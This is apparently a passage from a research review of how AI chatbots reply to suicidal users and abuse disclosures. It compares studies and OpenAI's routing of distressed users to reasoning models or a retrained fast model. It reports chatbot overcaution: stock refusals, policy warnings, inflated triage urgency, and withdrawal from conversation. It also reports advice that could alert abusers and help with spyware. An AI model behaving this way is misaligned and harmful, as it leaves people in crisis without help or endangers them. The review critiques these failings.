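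| GPT-4o-mini | 39.4% | 56.7% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% | 26.7% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 17.8% | 18.6% | 2.2% | 1.9% |

The label raised the average share of risky replies across the eight models from 44.1% to 51.3%, while the protocol lowered it to 3.3%. The protocol also reduced refusals and other non-engagement where they were common, from 21.5% to 10.7% for Phi-4-mini and from 12.9% to 1.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. With both the label and the protocol, Phi-4-mini's rate fell to 0.7%.

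On the other two sets of posts, the label alone had mixed effects. For the posts from X, it reduced the share of risky replies from 15.7% to 3.7% for Qwen3.5-9B but raised it from 24.3% to 67.4% for Gemma-3-27B. With the label, Gemma's replies missed fewer signs of danger, but the share containing inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Goel and colleagues describe inaccuracies that included irrelevant or unreliable resources and unsuitable advice to escalate.

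However, the label condition tested more than recognition. For the Reddit posts, its prompt also included an instruction not to mention the labels explicitly. A model could easily follow that instruction by avoiding the subject of suicide, and the judge would then mark the reply as inattentive. This may explain part of the increase in risk. A cleaner experiment would provide the label without restricting what the model could say about it.

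The protocol reduced risk significantly in all but two comparisons, both with the posts from X. Gemini-3.8-Flash's rate went from 16.9% to 16.5%, and gpt-oss-20b's fell from 14.8% to 7.4%. Adding the label lowered both to 2.1%. With the protocol alone, each model had to choose the level of concern itself, whereas the label set it to "elevated" for these posts. Gemini may have chosen the standard level for some of them, where the instructions are not to raise suicide unless the post calls for it. If so, recognising risk still mattered, because the level determined which instructions the model followed.

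Goel and colleagues also suppressed the internal activity associated with refusal in two models. This made the models refuse less but usually made their replies riskier.

None of the judge's 29 items measures whether a reply reads like a script, and crisis replies that follow the same six steps every time easily could read that way. The tests also used posts from collections about suicide and self-harm, where a model that treated every sad message as a crisis would do well, so they can't measure how often the protocol would cause false alarms in ordinary conversations.

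### Instructions compared with extra thought

The protocol-only prompt did ask for a little deliberation, telling the model to assess the risk silently and choose a level before replying. When the researchers also supplied the level as a label, the prompt no longer asked for this assessment. Risky replies to the Reddit posts were no more common without the assessment, averaging 2.5% compared with 3.3% with it. The written steps for the reply therefore seem to account for most of the benefit.

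Models that write no reasoning trace, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, also improved greatly with the protocol. What a model is told to consider may therefore matter more than how long it reasons, but Goel and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort, so they can't compare the two directly.

Instructions don't always help, as the therapeutic prompt in *K-Bench* showed. That prompt asked only for a general style, and many of the models already scored highly. Goel and colleagues specified what the reply had to contain, and the models they tested had far more errors to correct. A protocol is probably most useful when it includes a step that the model often leaves out.

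An experiment could separate the two effects by running the same reasoning model with and without the protocol at several effort settings. If reasoning helps a model choose the right level of concern, extra effort should help most when the message is ambiguous and the model has to choose the level itself. The benefit should shrink when researchers supply the level. Any remaining improvement must come from better wording or a better choice of what to include.

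## When caution becomes evasion

Making a chatbot more cautious about suicide can leave a person who asks for help with only a refusal or a phone number. Extra deliberation could have this effect, but much of the evasion researchers have measured came from models that don't reason before replying.

### Which questions deserve an answer

The chatbots that McBain and colleagues tested at RAND, a research organisation, also left some harmless questions unanswered. The researchers counted a reply as direct if it answered the question, for example by naming the US state with the highest suicide rate, and as indirect if it declined to give such statistics. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered 'High Risk' Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, ChatGPT gave direct answers to 78% of high-risk questions but only 73% of low-risk ones.

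ChatGPT was especially unlikely to answer requests for help, including one about the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts. Yet ChatGPT and Claude directly answered some questions about how lethal suicide methods are. Gemini was less likely than the other two to answer questions about suicide, whatever their level of risk.

Almost anyone who asks a chatbot about crisis resources can use a direct answer, whether they are suicidal, worried about a friend or writing an essay. A direct answer about how lethal a method is may be harmless to the essay writer but could contribute to the death of someone in danger. A chatbot's overall refusal rate combines refusals that protect people with refusals that keep them from getting help, so it can't measure safety.

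McBain and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro in October 2024. None of these models writes out reasoning before it answers, so deliberation can't explain their evasive replies. The researchers also used cloud services for developers rather than consumer apps. The likely causes are therefore the models' training and any filters in the cloud services.

### The same model in an app

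For *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (2026), Cantor, Huang and colleagues put 30 questions to five newer models in March 2026. They asked each model every question 100 times through a developer interface, with no system prompt, and 100 times through the consumer app, where the company may add a system prompt, filters and ready-made refusals. A judge model classified the 30,000 replies as direct or indirect, and its labels matched those of human coders on 96.3% of a sample.

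The models answered directly 77.4% of the time through the developer interfaces and 62.2% in the apps. For very-high-risk questions, the rates were 24.8% and 4.6%. The apps therefore look safer on average, but products differed widely on individual questions. The table compares the six very-high-risk questions with four requests for help: two for advice about suicidal thoughts, one for online resources and one for advice about a suicidal friend. Each pair of figures gives the developer interface first and the app second.

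| Model | Very-high-risk questions answered directly | Requests for help answered directly |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 0.2% → 5.8% | 100% → 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.2% → 0% | 99.5% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% → 14.3% | 99.0% → 97.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43.0% → 2.7% | 100% → 38.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 16.7% → 0.2% | 100% → 95.0% |

An app can evidently withhold dangerous detail and still answer people who ask for help. Claude's app gave no direct answers to the most dangerous questions but answered every request for help. Grok's app also withheld nearly all the dangerous answers, but it never directly answered either request for advice about suicidal thoughts. Grok had answered both every time through the developer interface.

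These results also show that a single overall rate can mislead. Across both routes, ChatGPT answered 64.6% of all questions directly and Grok 64.5%. But ChatGPT directly answered 3.0% of the very-high-risk questions and 98.9% of the requests for help, while Grok answered 22.8% and 69.1%. Separate rates for each risk level don't fully solve the problem, because clinicians had rated both requests for advice about suicidal thoughts as medium risk, along with questions about buying a firearm. A chatbot could lower its direct-answer rate for medium-risk questions by refusing either kind.

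A reply's directness is an unreliable measure of its quality. In one example from Cantor and colleagues, a direct reply to a person with suicidal thoughts told them to call or text a crisis line. An indirect reply to the same message said the chatbot couldn't help with requests related to self-harm, then pointed to a source of support. Both contain a referral, so Grok's zero doesn't mean its app offered nothing. But the indirect reply starts by rejecting the person who asked. Another indirect reply, to a question about methods, cheerfully said that a search had found nothing and suggested rephrasing. The scoring treats it like a careful refusal, although it misses the possible danger and encourages another attempt.

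The gap between the two routes suggests that the companies' additions were the main cause of evasion in Grok's app. The version of Grok that answered every request for help was a non-reasoning model, so it didn't need to deliberate to answer well. Outsiders can't tell exactly which addition was responsible, because OpenAI and Meta don't publish their apps' system prompts, and the prompts that Anthropic and xAI publish are only one part of their products. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Study* (2026), Anthropic listed expert-informed training and classifiers that recognise signs of crisis and bring up support in real time. Cantor and colleagues did not vary reasoning effort, so they can't rule out that reasoning had a smaller effect in some apps.

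ChatGPT's odd pattern from 2024 has disappeared. Through the developer interface, GPT-5.3 directly answered every low-risk question on every attempt, and 61.4% of the high-risk ones. The app also gave a direct answer every time to the question about online resources, which ChatGPT had previously tended to avoid.

### Where the 4% figure comes from

*AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) suggests that chatbots may have overcorrected towards caution. The researchers work at Crisis Text Line, a US service that offers support by text message. They cite a finding that only 4% of chatbot replies to suicide-related queries contained evidence-based prevention content.

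The figure, 6 of 150 replies, comes from *The Goldilocks Zone* (Van Meter, Wheaton and colleagues, 2025). Between February and May 2024, the researchers entered ten queries three times each into ChatGPT 3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 for private health data, Gemini and Bing Copilot. The queries came from popular searches and from the search histories of people who were later hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Six of the ten queries were about methods, and only one expressed distress without mentioning suicide or a method.

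Two clinical psychologists coded each reply for seven features, including whether it drew on tested interventions, such as advice on making a safety plan that identifies a person's triggers and ways of coping. Most replies (79%) were supportive, but only 24% gave a crisis line number and 11% asked a follow-up question. The three OpenAI tools never gave a crisis line number. Gemini included one of these numbers in 29 of its 30 replies, but only 6 of the 30 had an empathic tone.

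The 4% figure is accurate for this test but easy to read too much into. A reply that urged the user to call a crisis line didn't count towards it, and neither did a good question about what the user meant. The tools are also more than two years old, and most of the queries resembled web searches, in which people rarely explain how they feel.

Van Meter and colleagues found signs that much of the caution came from fixed restrictions rather than fresh consideration of each message. The version of GPT-4 for health data gave the same replies in every session and almost the same apology to nearly every query. It also treated one query about a method as a complaint of physical pain and advised the user to seek medical attention. ChatGPT 3.5 and the public GPT-4 attached policy warnings to 28 of their 60 replies.

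The researchers suggest that legal risk may partly explain such restrictions. US law protects search engines from liability for other people's content, but it may not protect a company whose model writes the content. A developer worried about liability might prefer a stock refusal even if its model could give a much better reply.

### Sending too many people to urgent care

Excessive caution can also mean treating ordinary distress as an emergency. Triage means sorting people by how urgently they need help and what kind they need. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) tested how well chatbots judge urgency, using 112 fictional cases at four levels. Each chatbot received one long message with all the relevant facts and had to choose a level.

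The chatbots chose the correct level of urgency for 94.4% of emergencies, but for only 46.2% of routine cases and 19.6% of cases that needed an assessment within a week. Of their 786 errors, 763 overstated the urgency. They rated 23 of 415 emergencies too low, each time recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. In those cases, the chatbots often identified that the person had deteriorated severely or could no longer stay safe, but gave more weight to the absence of suicidal intent or violence.

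Some of the apparent over-caution may reflect debatable labels. Pairs of clinicians chose the same urgency level only 63.1% of the time. Where at least three quarters of clinicians agreed, 36.1% of the chatbots' choices were too urgent by the study's original labels, but only 23.1% by the clinicians' own ratings.

The chatbots were much better at ranking the cases than at choosing a level. The researchers measured ranking with Kendall's τ*b*, which equals 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Every chatbot scored between 0.785 and 0.867, yet their accuracy in choosing a level ranged from 42.0% to 71.6%. The chatbots differed mainly in how serious a case had to be before they moved it up a level.

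Weilnhammer and colleagues corrected each chatbot's answers with a simple relabelling rule. For example, a rule might change one chatbot's "within 48 hours" to "within a week" but leave its emergency answers unchanged. On reworded messages about the same cases, the rules raised average accuracy from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot caught fewer emergencies. The rules may work less well on new cases, but the gain suggests that much of the over-caution came from badly placed thresholds, which longer reasoning about each case would not necessarily correct.

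The study does not compare versions of the same model with and without reasoning, so its token counts allow only a rough check of reasoning's effect. GPT-5 produced about 1,780 tokens per case and GPT-4o about 160, but their accuracy was similar, at 45.5% and 42.0%, and both caught every emergency. Grok-4 was the most accurate, at 71.8%, with about 640 tokens. Across all 15 chatbots, there is almost no rank correlation between tokens and accuracy (about 0.02). The models differ in many other ways and the counts may omit some hidden reasoning, so these figures can't show whether reasoning made any of the models more or less cautious.

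An urgent referral isn't evasive in itself. But if a chatbot tells someone with a routine problem to go to an emergency department, the advice doesn't fit what they said, and they may trust the chatbot less when the danger is real.

### Evasion over several turns

A reply can look good on its own and still form part of an evasive conversation. In a study by Judd and colleagues, clinicians and trainees disclosed one risk factor after another to OLMo-2-32b over up to seven turns and coded 829 of the model's replies. The model nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the person to seek support, but it named a specific resource in only 41% of replies and invited the person to keep talking in 14%.

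As the risk factors accumulated, the model acknowledged risk more often, with the odds rising by 62% roughly every two turns. But when the latest message disclosed past self-injury, the estimated chance that the model would invite the person to keep talking fell from about 5% on the first turn to 0.8% on the seventh. A late reply could therefore be kind, name the danger and recommend a professional without giving any sign that the person could keep talking.

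The number of risk factors rose with the number of turns, and there were no comparison conversations about ordinary subjects, so perhaps OLMo invites less talk as any conversation gets longer. The test also covered only one model and five orders of disclosure, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

This withdrawal probably comes from training. Deliberation can't explain it, because OLMo-2-32b doesn't write out reasoning before it replies, and neither can a consumer app, because the researchers ran the model themselves. OLMo's training data are public, so other researchers could search them for examples that teach the model to close a conversation after a disclosure.

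### What evasive replies do to users

Judd and colleagues argue that a person who turned to a chatbot to avoid judgement may experience its withdrawal as stigma. Earlier research links stigma to further depression, distrust and poorer adherence to treatment. They also cite a review of nearly 50 years of trials in which interventions that addressed suicide explicitly worked consistently better than those that avoided it. These are good reasons to expect harm from evasion, but they come from research on people, and the "clients" in Judd and colleagues' own study were clinicians playing a part.

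There are few reports from actual users. A systematic review, *The Application and Ethical Implication of Generative AI in Mental Health*, describes cases in which models abruptly ended high-risk conversations without explanation and left users feeling abandoned or disoriented. Zuromski and colleagues cite qualitative research with adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, despite the chatbots' referrals, and some found the referral distressing. Such research can show how users feel about a referral, but it can't show how often referrals fail, partly because people who called the line and stopped using the chatbot may be less likely to take part.

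More engagement also carries a risk. Zuromski and colleagues warn that warm, validating replies could persuade young people that they already have enough help, so they wait longer to contact a parent or professional. They found no prospective studies of how chatbot conversations affect young people's suicide risk or use of treatment, so it is unknown whether evasive replies or overly absorbing ones do more harm.

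### When a hotline number is enough

When a chatbot can't judge a user's risk, referring them to a crisis line is a defensible minimum. The chatbot can't see the user, check what they say or send anyone to them, and a short first message may not show whether they are curious or in crisis. A hotline number takes one line and leads to a trained person. According to Zuromski and colleagues, text-based crisis services staffed by people reduce short-term distress, although there isn't enough evidence that they reduce suicidal thoughts or behaviour in young people.

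Elbarbary and colleagues report a test of commercial chatbot apps in which 48% of the apps never directed a suicidal user to emergency services. Zuromski and colleagues call crisis resources a "bare minimum" but consider them insufficient, because the person in crisis still has to take the next step. They suggest testing whether a chatbot could ask what is stopping the person from calling, or connect them directly to a counsellor.

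The case for giving only a referral is strongest at the first message and weakens as the conversation continues. The chatbots in the triage study ranked cases well when they had all the facts, so when a chatbot can't judge risk, it may often be because it lacks information. A general-purpose chatbot can give the user a number to call and also ask whether they are safe, so a referral alone is hard to justify by the seventh turn.

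Some systems can't manage that conversation. Cantor and colleagues give the example of a child who tells a video game character about having suicidal thoughts. The game's developer has connected the character to a language model without planning for a crisis. A fixed message with the correct crisis line number would be much safer there than an improvised reply.

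## Replies to disclosures of abuse

Showing a crisis line number is probably riskier when a user discloses abuse than when they disclose suicidal thoughts, because an abusive partner may read their phone. The abuser may be in the next room, know the passcode or pay for the account. Dartmouth-Hitchcock's *Supporting survivors of intimate partner violence* (2026), a guide for mental health professionals, advises them to assume that discussing relationships or safety in front of an abuser may put clients or their children at risk. A chatbot can't see who else is in the room, and the conversation may stay on the device afterwards.

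Advice that sounds right can also make things worse. Violence often escalates around a separation, especially when the abuser is very controlling, so a reply that urges someone to leave tonight could get them hurt if they have no plan. *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) includes a partner's threat to kill someone who leaves among its examples of high-risk disclosures. Encouraging the user to confide in someone close, which is usually good advice after a disclosure of suicidal thoughts, can backfire if that person is the abuser or will tell the abuser.

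In the United States, therapists, teachers and many other professionals must report suspected child abuse to the authorities, while the rules on violence between adults vary by state. Santos and colleagues note that these laws don't currently bind chatbots. But a chatbot that refers a child to a school counsellor may set off an official investigation that the child doesn't expect. The referral may still be right, and an honest reply would explain in simple words that the counsellor might have to tell someone whose job is to keep children safe.

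### The LIVES steps

The World Health Organization teaches health workers five steps, known by the acronym LIVES, for responding to women who disclose partner or sexual violence. The right-hand column below shows one way to apply each step to a chatbot.

| Step | What the health worker does | What a chatbot could do |
|---|---|---|
| Listen | Pays close attention, without judging | Respond to what the user described before giving advice |
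| Inquire | Asks about needs and concerns | Ask what the user is most worried about now |
| Validate | Shows that they believe the person and don't blame them | Say that the violence isn't the user's fault |
| Enhance safety | Helps make a plan in case the violence happens again | Ask whether the user is in danger and whether anyone can read the chat |
| Support | Connects the person with services and other help | Offer a specialist service and a safer way to contact it |

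"Inquire" means asking about the person's needs, not for evidence of the abuse. A health worker doesn't need to settle what happened before helping. The method assumes a private conversation, which a clinician can arrange by asking a partner to wait outside. A chatbot can only ask whether the user has privacy, and the abuser may be the one who answers.

### Sentio's comparison of six models

Santos and colleagues ran one of the few comparisons of general-purpose chatbots to include prompts about abuse. They worked with Sentio University, which published the results in 2025, before the peer-reviewed version appeared. Four licensed psychologists wrote prompts that would require a therapist to stop and assess the danger. The paper lists 10 prompts about domestic violence, abuse and coercion and 10 about inappropriate behaviour towards children, as well as others about suicide, threats to other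 people, psychosis and neglect of dependent adults.

The researchers sent each prompt in a new session to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 8B and a version of Grok. Clinicians coded the replies for the five behaviours in the codebook that Judd and colleagues used. Three experts who coded a shared set reached a kappa of 0.775, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

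Claude had the highest average score, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by Gemini at 0.67 and DeepSeek at 0.60. The other three scored below 0.5. ChatGPT expressed empathy and encouraged the user to seek help in every reply, but named the specific danger in fewer than half. Grok never gave a specific resource, but it and Claude usually invited the user to keep talking, which the other four models never did.

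These averages combine all the categories, so they can't show which model replied best to abuse. They may also come from only six prompts. The paper lists 68 prompts but reports only 30 responses per model, and the exact scores it gives for individual behaviours are all multiples of one sixth (0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and so on). Six prompts would produce that pattern, but 30 replies would be unlikely to. Six prompts scored on five behaviours would also give 30 scores per model, which may be what the paper counts as responses. If so, the abuse results may come from only one or two messages.

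The published excerpts are more informative than the scores. In one test, the user mentioned bruises after fights with a husband who said the user was overreacting. DeepSeek told the user they were not overreacting, Llama gave the number of a domestic violence hotline, and Claude offered to talk through the options. None of the excerpts includes a question about whether the husband is nearby or could read the conversation. The codebook has no item for checking whether it is safe to talk, so a reply could get full marks without doing so.

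The scoring also treats each behaviour as good whenever it appears. Sentio University's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* acknowledges that this may be wrong for inviting the user to keep talking. The invitation could support a person until they reach human help, but a system that can't ensure anyone's safety might do better to end the conversation and urge the user to contact a person or service.

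In another test, a child reported that a teacher had asked for sexual images. All six models told the child to get help from a trusted adult, and some added that the child was not in trouble. In five of the six excerpts, the first example of a trusted adult was a parent. That is sensible here, but it would be a serious mistake if the child had disclosed abuse by a parent. DeepSeek's advice to keep telling other adults if the first one didn't help would be useful in either case.

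### Advice that could alert the abuser

In a larger study, *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) tested the practical advice chatbots give people whose partners use technology to monitor, harass or control them. They selected 193 questions from research interviews, Reddit and Quora, covering 17 types of abuse. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7, and two chatbots built for survivors of partner violence: Ruth, which the US National Domestic Violence Hotline recommends, and Aimee.

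Two researchers rated chatbot replies for accuracy, completeness and safety, checking them against guidance from organisations that support survivors and other sources. On a shared set of 30 replies, their agreement (kappa) was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety. They rated 268 replies to questions from apparent survivors and found at least one fault in 86% of them. The share of unsafe replies ranged from 54% for GPT-4o to 74% for Aimee. The specialised chatbots did no better overall than the general-purpose ones.

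Most of the safety problems were omissions. The two most common were failing to warn that an action could tip off the abuser (recorded 88 times) and failing to warn that a change could lead to escalation (80 times). For example, if someone finds spyware on their phone and a chatbot recommends a factory reset, the reset might remove the spyware, but it could also destroy evidence and show the abuser that the user has found it. Some spyware can survive a reset, so the user might face an angry partner and still be under surveillance.

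The models did not need to detect the abuse. The prompt for GPT-4o stated that the user was a victim of partner abuse and instructed the model to act as an advocate and put the user's safety first. Even so, the model often left out the warnings. This resembles the gap between recognising a suicidal crisis and giving the right safety steps. A general instruction to prioritise safety evidently wasn't enough. A protocol that required a check for escalation before any change to a device might have worked better, but Prakash and colleagues did not test one.

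They also surveyed 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Some found the replies "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow, and some worried that the advice ignored the possibility of escalation. A long reply is a particular problem for someone who can use the phone only while a partner is in the shower, so the most urgent warning should come first.

Of the 193 questions, 54 appeared to come from people who might want to monitor a partner. All four models could assist abusers, and Ruth and Aimee answered about two thirds of these questions. An abuser can also pose as a victim to learn how to track someone. A chatbot can treat a person's account of abuse with respect and still refuse to explain how to install spyware on someone else's phone.

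### A rubric for harm from others

Large tests of chatbots in crises have often concentrated on dangers other than abuse. Transluce's evaluation, for example, covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania. On 25 September 2026, Spring Health (2026), the company behind the VERA-MH suicide-risk test, invited public comment on a separate rubric for harm from others. According to TechTarget's *New framework aims to drive ethical AI use in mental health*, the company had earlier planned to extend the test to self-harm, harm to others and harm from others. VERA-MH is open, so any company can use it and publish its scores.

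The criteria in the existing suicide rubric would need to change for abuse cases. The rubric gives replies credit for encouraging a user to contact people they know, but in an abuse case, that should depend on whether those people are safe. Urging immediate action should count against a reply if the action could provoke the abuser. Simulated conversations would also need situations that suicide tests rarely include, such as a user who stops typing when someone comes home, or a partner who takes the phone and asks what the last few messages were about.

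A good score on such a test would not show that a chatbot made anyone safer. Bailo, Carsana and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence*, reviewed 27 sources on AI tools for survivors and the services that support them. Sixteen went no further than technical development, technical testing or a plan. The other 11 included user surveys, audits and interviews. None both tested a tool within a working service and documented how it handed people over to human staff. The review also warns that a tool whose model performs well can still be unsafe if it leaves a digital trace that an abuser can exploit.

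Research on children is especially scarce. *Conversational AI for Child Abuse Detection Through Multistage Counseling* notes that few studies have applied conversational AI to counselling for child abuse victims. For sexual abuse, tests also need to check whether replies blame the victim. *Reproduced by the Machine* (2026) examines whether chatbots repeat rape myths when users ask about intimate images shared without consent. Rape myths are false beliefs that excuse sexual violence or shift the blame for it.

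### When a question helps and when it sounds like doubt

Suppose a user writes, "My boyfriend checks my phone every night. I'm changing all my passwords this evening. What order should I do them in?" A model could answer immediately with a correct list, or it could first ask questions whose answers might change its advice, such as "Could he see this chat?" and "What might he do if he finds he's locked out?" If the user replies that he broke a door the last time she changed her PIN, she may be safer leaving the passwords alone for now and using a device he has never handled to contact a domestic violence advocate.

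Suppose the user writes, "My husband shoved me into a door frame last night. He keeps telling me I tripped." A cautious model might reply, "I'm sorry you're hurt. Are you sure he pushed you, or could you have lost your balance?" This question may only be an attempt to resolve two conflicting accounts, but it repeats what her husband keeps telling her. Her answer would also change little, because the model would still have to ask whether she is hurt or in danger. A better reply would be, "I'm sorry he did that to you. It isn't your fault. Are you safe right now, and is this a private place to talk?"

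One of the replies in Sentio's comparison came close to this mistake. Santos and colleagues print two versions of Grok's reply to the message about bruises. One includes "you know what happened", and the other includes "if you're sure they're from your fights". Grok went on to say "Trust yourself", so the reply was probably meant to be supportive, but a person whose husband disputes the cause of the bruises could easily notice the "if".

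Many survivors have already been disbelieved. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, a Finnish survivor said that a family counselling clinic and a church worker had responded to reports of abuse with "Nonsense, try to get along", and expected that a chatbot would never respond like that. Others liked the idea of a chatbot because it would be anonymous and less judgemental than a person. *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) describes stigma, shame and fear of judgement as barriers to getting help, especially for men. A man who discloses violence by his wife may therefore hear doubt in a neutral question.

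Leading or repeated questions can also distort a child's account of abuse and complicate a later investigation. A chatbot can ask only whether the child is safe now and which adults feel safe, then leave the details of the abuse to someone trained to interview children.

The available tests show little about whether deliberation would help a model choose better questions. Santos and colleagues compared different models, and Prakash and colleagues used no reasoning models or extended thinking. Neither study varied response delay or explicit hesitation. Two of the models, Ruth and Aimee, sometimes began by asking questions, but the researchers told them to skip these so that all four models would answer in a single turn. The study therefore can't show whether those questions would have led to safer advice.

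K-Bench comes closer to testing replies to abuse because some of its simulated patients faced domestic violence, but its averages combine several kinds of risk, so they don't show whether reasoning affects those replies. Delay may matter more here than in other crises, since a reply delayed by forty seconds could arrive just as the abuser picks up the phone.

Survivors and advocates could rate the replies in an experiment that varied only reasoning effort. They would need to count questions about present danger separately from questions that cast doubt on the person's account, because both would score the same in a simple count of clarifying questions.

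## What happened when products routed distressed users to reasoning models

For a short time in autumn 2025, distressed ChatGPT users could get a reply from a reasoning model even if they had chosen a faster one. OpenAI then retrained the fast model and began sending many of these users' messages to it instead. The company's reports from that period compare fast and reasoning models on conversations about suicide, delusions and emotional dependence.

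### From the plan to the reversal

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced a plan to send ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking, whichever model the user had selected. ChatGPT already had a router, software that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the conversation, and OpenAI planned to have it look for these signs too. The company expected longer reasoning and deliberative alignment to produce better replies.

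By late September, OpenAI was testing a broader version of this routing. In a statement quoted by the developer Simon Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said it applied to "sensitive and emotional topics". ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations. Each switch was temporary because the router chose a model separately for each message. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

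Switching models message by message could interrupt a safety check. Suppose a user writes that they don't want to wake up tomorrow, and the router sends the message to a reasoning model, which asks whether they are thinking of suicide. The user answers, "No, forget it, just tired." If the router detects no distress in that answer, the default model writes the next reply and may offer only sleep tips. A router that assesses the whole conversation might avoid this, but it would have to keep the user with the reasoning model even after their messages no longer sounded alarming.

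Many users objected to the switching. Some had become attached to GPT-4o, an older model, and had chosen it over GPT-5. According to one user's technical analysis, described in The Decoder, harmless emotional or personal messages often triggered a switch, as did questions about the model's persona or awareness. Other users reported similar results. Critics found the practice patronising and wanted OpenAI to be more open about when and why it switched models.

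These were users' own tests, so they don't give a reliable rate of false alarms. But they raise doubts about how much extra reasoning the switch involved. Users identified the new model as "gpt-5-chat-safety", and OpenAI used "chat models" to mean its fast models, not its reasoning ones. Some people who complained about the router may therefore have received a more cautious reply without any extra deliberation.

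On 3 October, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* that it had retrained GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, with guidance from mental health experts to recognise distress, calm the conversation and suggest crisis resources where appropriate. OpenAI reported that Instant now performed "just as well" as GPT-5 Thinking on these messages. If a user had selected automatic switching or a non-reasoning model, the router would now send messages that showed signs of distress to Instant, so that help came more quickly.

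This is the clearest case of a company replacing added reasoning with better training in a live product. OpenAI had access to both models and to live conversations, and it chose the fast model. However, a fast model is also cheaper to run and more pleasant to use, and the announcement gave no figures, so the decision alone doesn't prove that the replies were equally good.

### How OpenAI measured the improvement

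On 27 October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that undesired replies had fallen by 65% to 80%. It counted a reply as undesired if it did not fully follow the company's written guides to sensitive conversations, which outside clinicians had reviewed.

OpenAI estimated that range from live conversations. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to compare the new model's replies with GPT-4o's, and ran automated tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each of three areas.

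| Area | Fall in undesired replies, live conversations | Fall compared with GPT-4o, clinicians' ratings | Replies that passed the automated test, August → October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

The live estimates are relative changes from the 15 August version of GPT-5, and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A 65% fall could mean that undesired replies dropped from 10% to 3.5% of sensitive conversations, or from 1% to 0.35%, which would spare far fewer people a bad reply.

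For suicide and self-harm, OpenAI attributed the 65% fall to "additional safeguards" as well as the new model. Those safeguards might include routing, so the live figure doesn't isolate the effect of the retraining. The automated test is better for this because it compares two versions of the fast model. The gain was large on suicide and self-harm, from 77% to 91%, and much larger on psychosis and mania.

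The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, so perhaps a quarter of their verdicts would have changed with a different clinician. That much disagreement would make a small difference between models hard to detect, but it is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 gave half as many undesired replies about suicide as GPT-4o. The two models differ in much more than their training on distress, though, so that training may not account for the whole reduction.

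### Fast and reasoning models on the same tests

Two weeks later, OpenAI published separate scores for the fast and reasoning models in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). Each score is the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions, psychosis or mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 46.6% |
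| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 81.2% |
| Self-harm, stated intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 95.9% |
| Self-harm, requests for instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 97.9% |

In August, the reasoning model scored higher than the fast model on all four tests, so OpenAI had good grounds for its plan to route distressed users to it. By October, the retrained fast model had overtaken it by a wide margin on delusions and emotional reliance. GPT-5 Thinking reasoned before every reply and still failed more than half of the conversations about delusions, psychosis or mania. The fast model passed nearly all of them after retraining, so GPT-5 Thinking evidently lacked training in how to respond well to delusions.

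The self-harm results don't fit the claim that Instant performed just as well. When users stated an intent to harm themselves, 10.7% of Instant's replies broke the rules, compared with 4.1% of the reasoning model's. When they asked for instructions, the rates were 5.7% and 2.1%. Retraining let Instant match the reasoning model on two of the problems, but apparently not on suicide and self-harm, where a bad reply is most likely to be fatal.

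That difference is less certain than it looks because OpenAI's scores for the same model changed between reports. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, Instant's score on stated intent rose from 87.4% for the August version to 93.3% for the October version. The November report shows no change between these versions. On requests for instructions, the October version scored 89.0% in the October report and 94.3% in the November report. These shifts of four or five points are about as large as the gaps between the fast and reasoning models, and neither report gives sample sizes or margins of error. Such shifts are far too small to explain the gain on delusions.

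Later models showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. In December 2025, OpenAI scored GPT-5.2 Thinking at 96.3% on self-harm and GPT-5.2 Instant at 93.8%. On delusions, psychosis and mania, Instant scored higher, with 99.5% to Thinking's 91.5%. The reasoning models' scores on that test had risen from 46.6% for GPT-5 to 68.4% for GPT-5.1 and 91.5% for GPT-5.2. All three reason before answering, so better training is again the most likely explanation for the improvement, though OpenAI also changed other things between versions.

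All these tests use unusually hard cases. OpenAI describes them as mostly very long conversations in which earlier turns contain bad replies from past models. A model does well if it recovers from those mistakes, for instance by declining to continue a fantasy that an older model encouraged. Safety routing involves a similar task, because the second model takes over a conversation that already contains the first model's replies.

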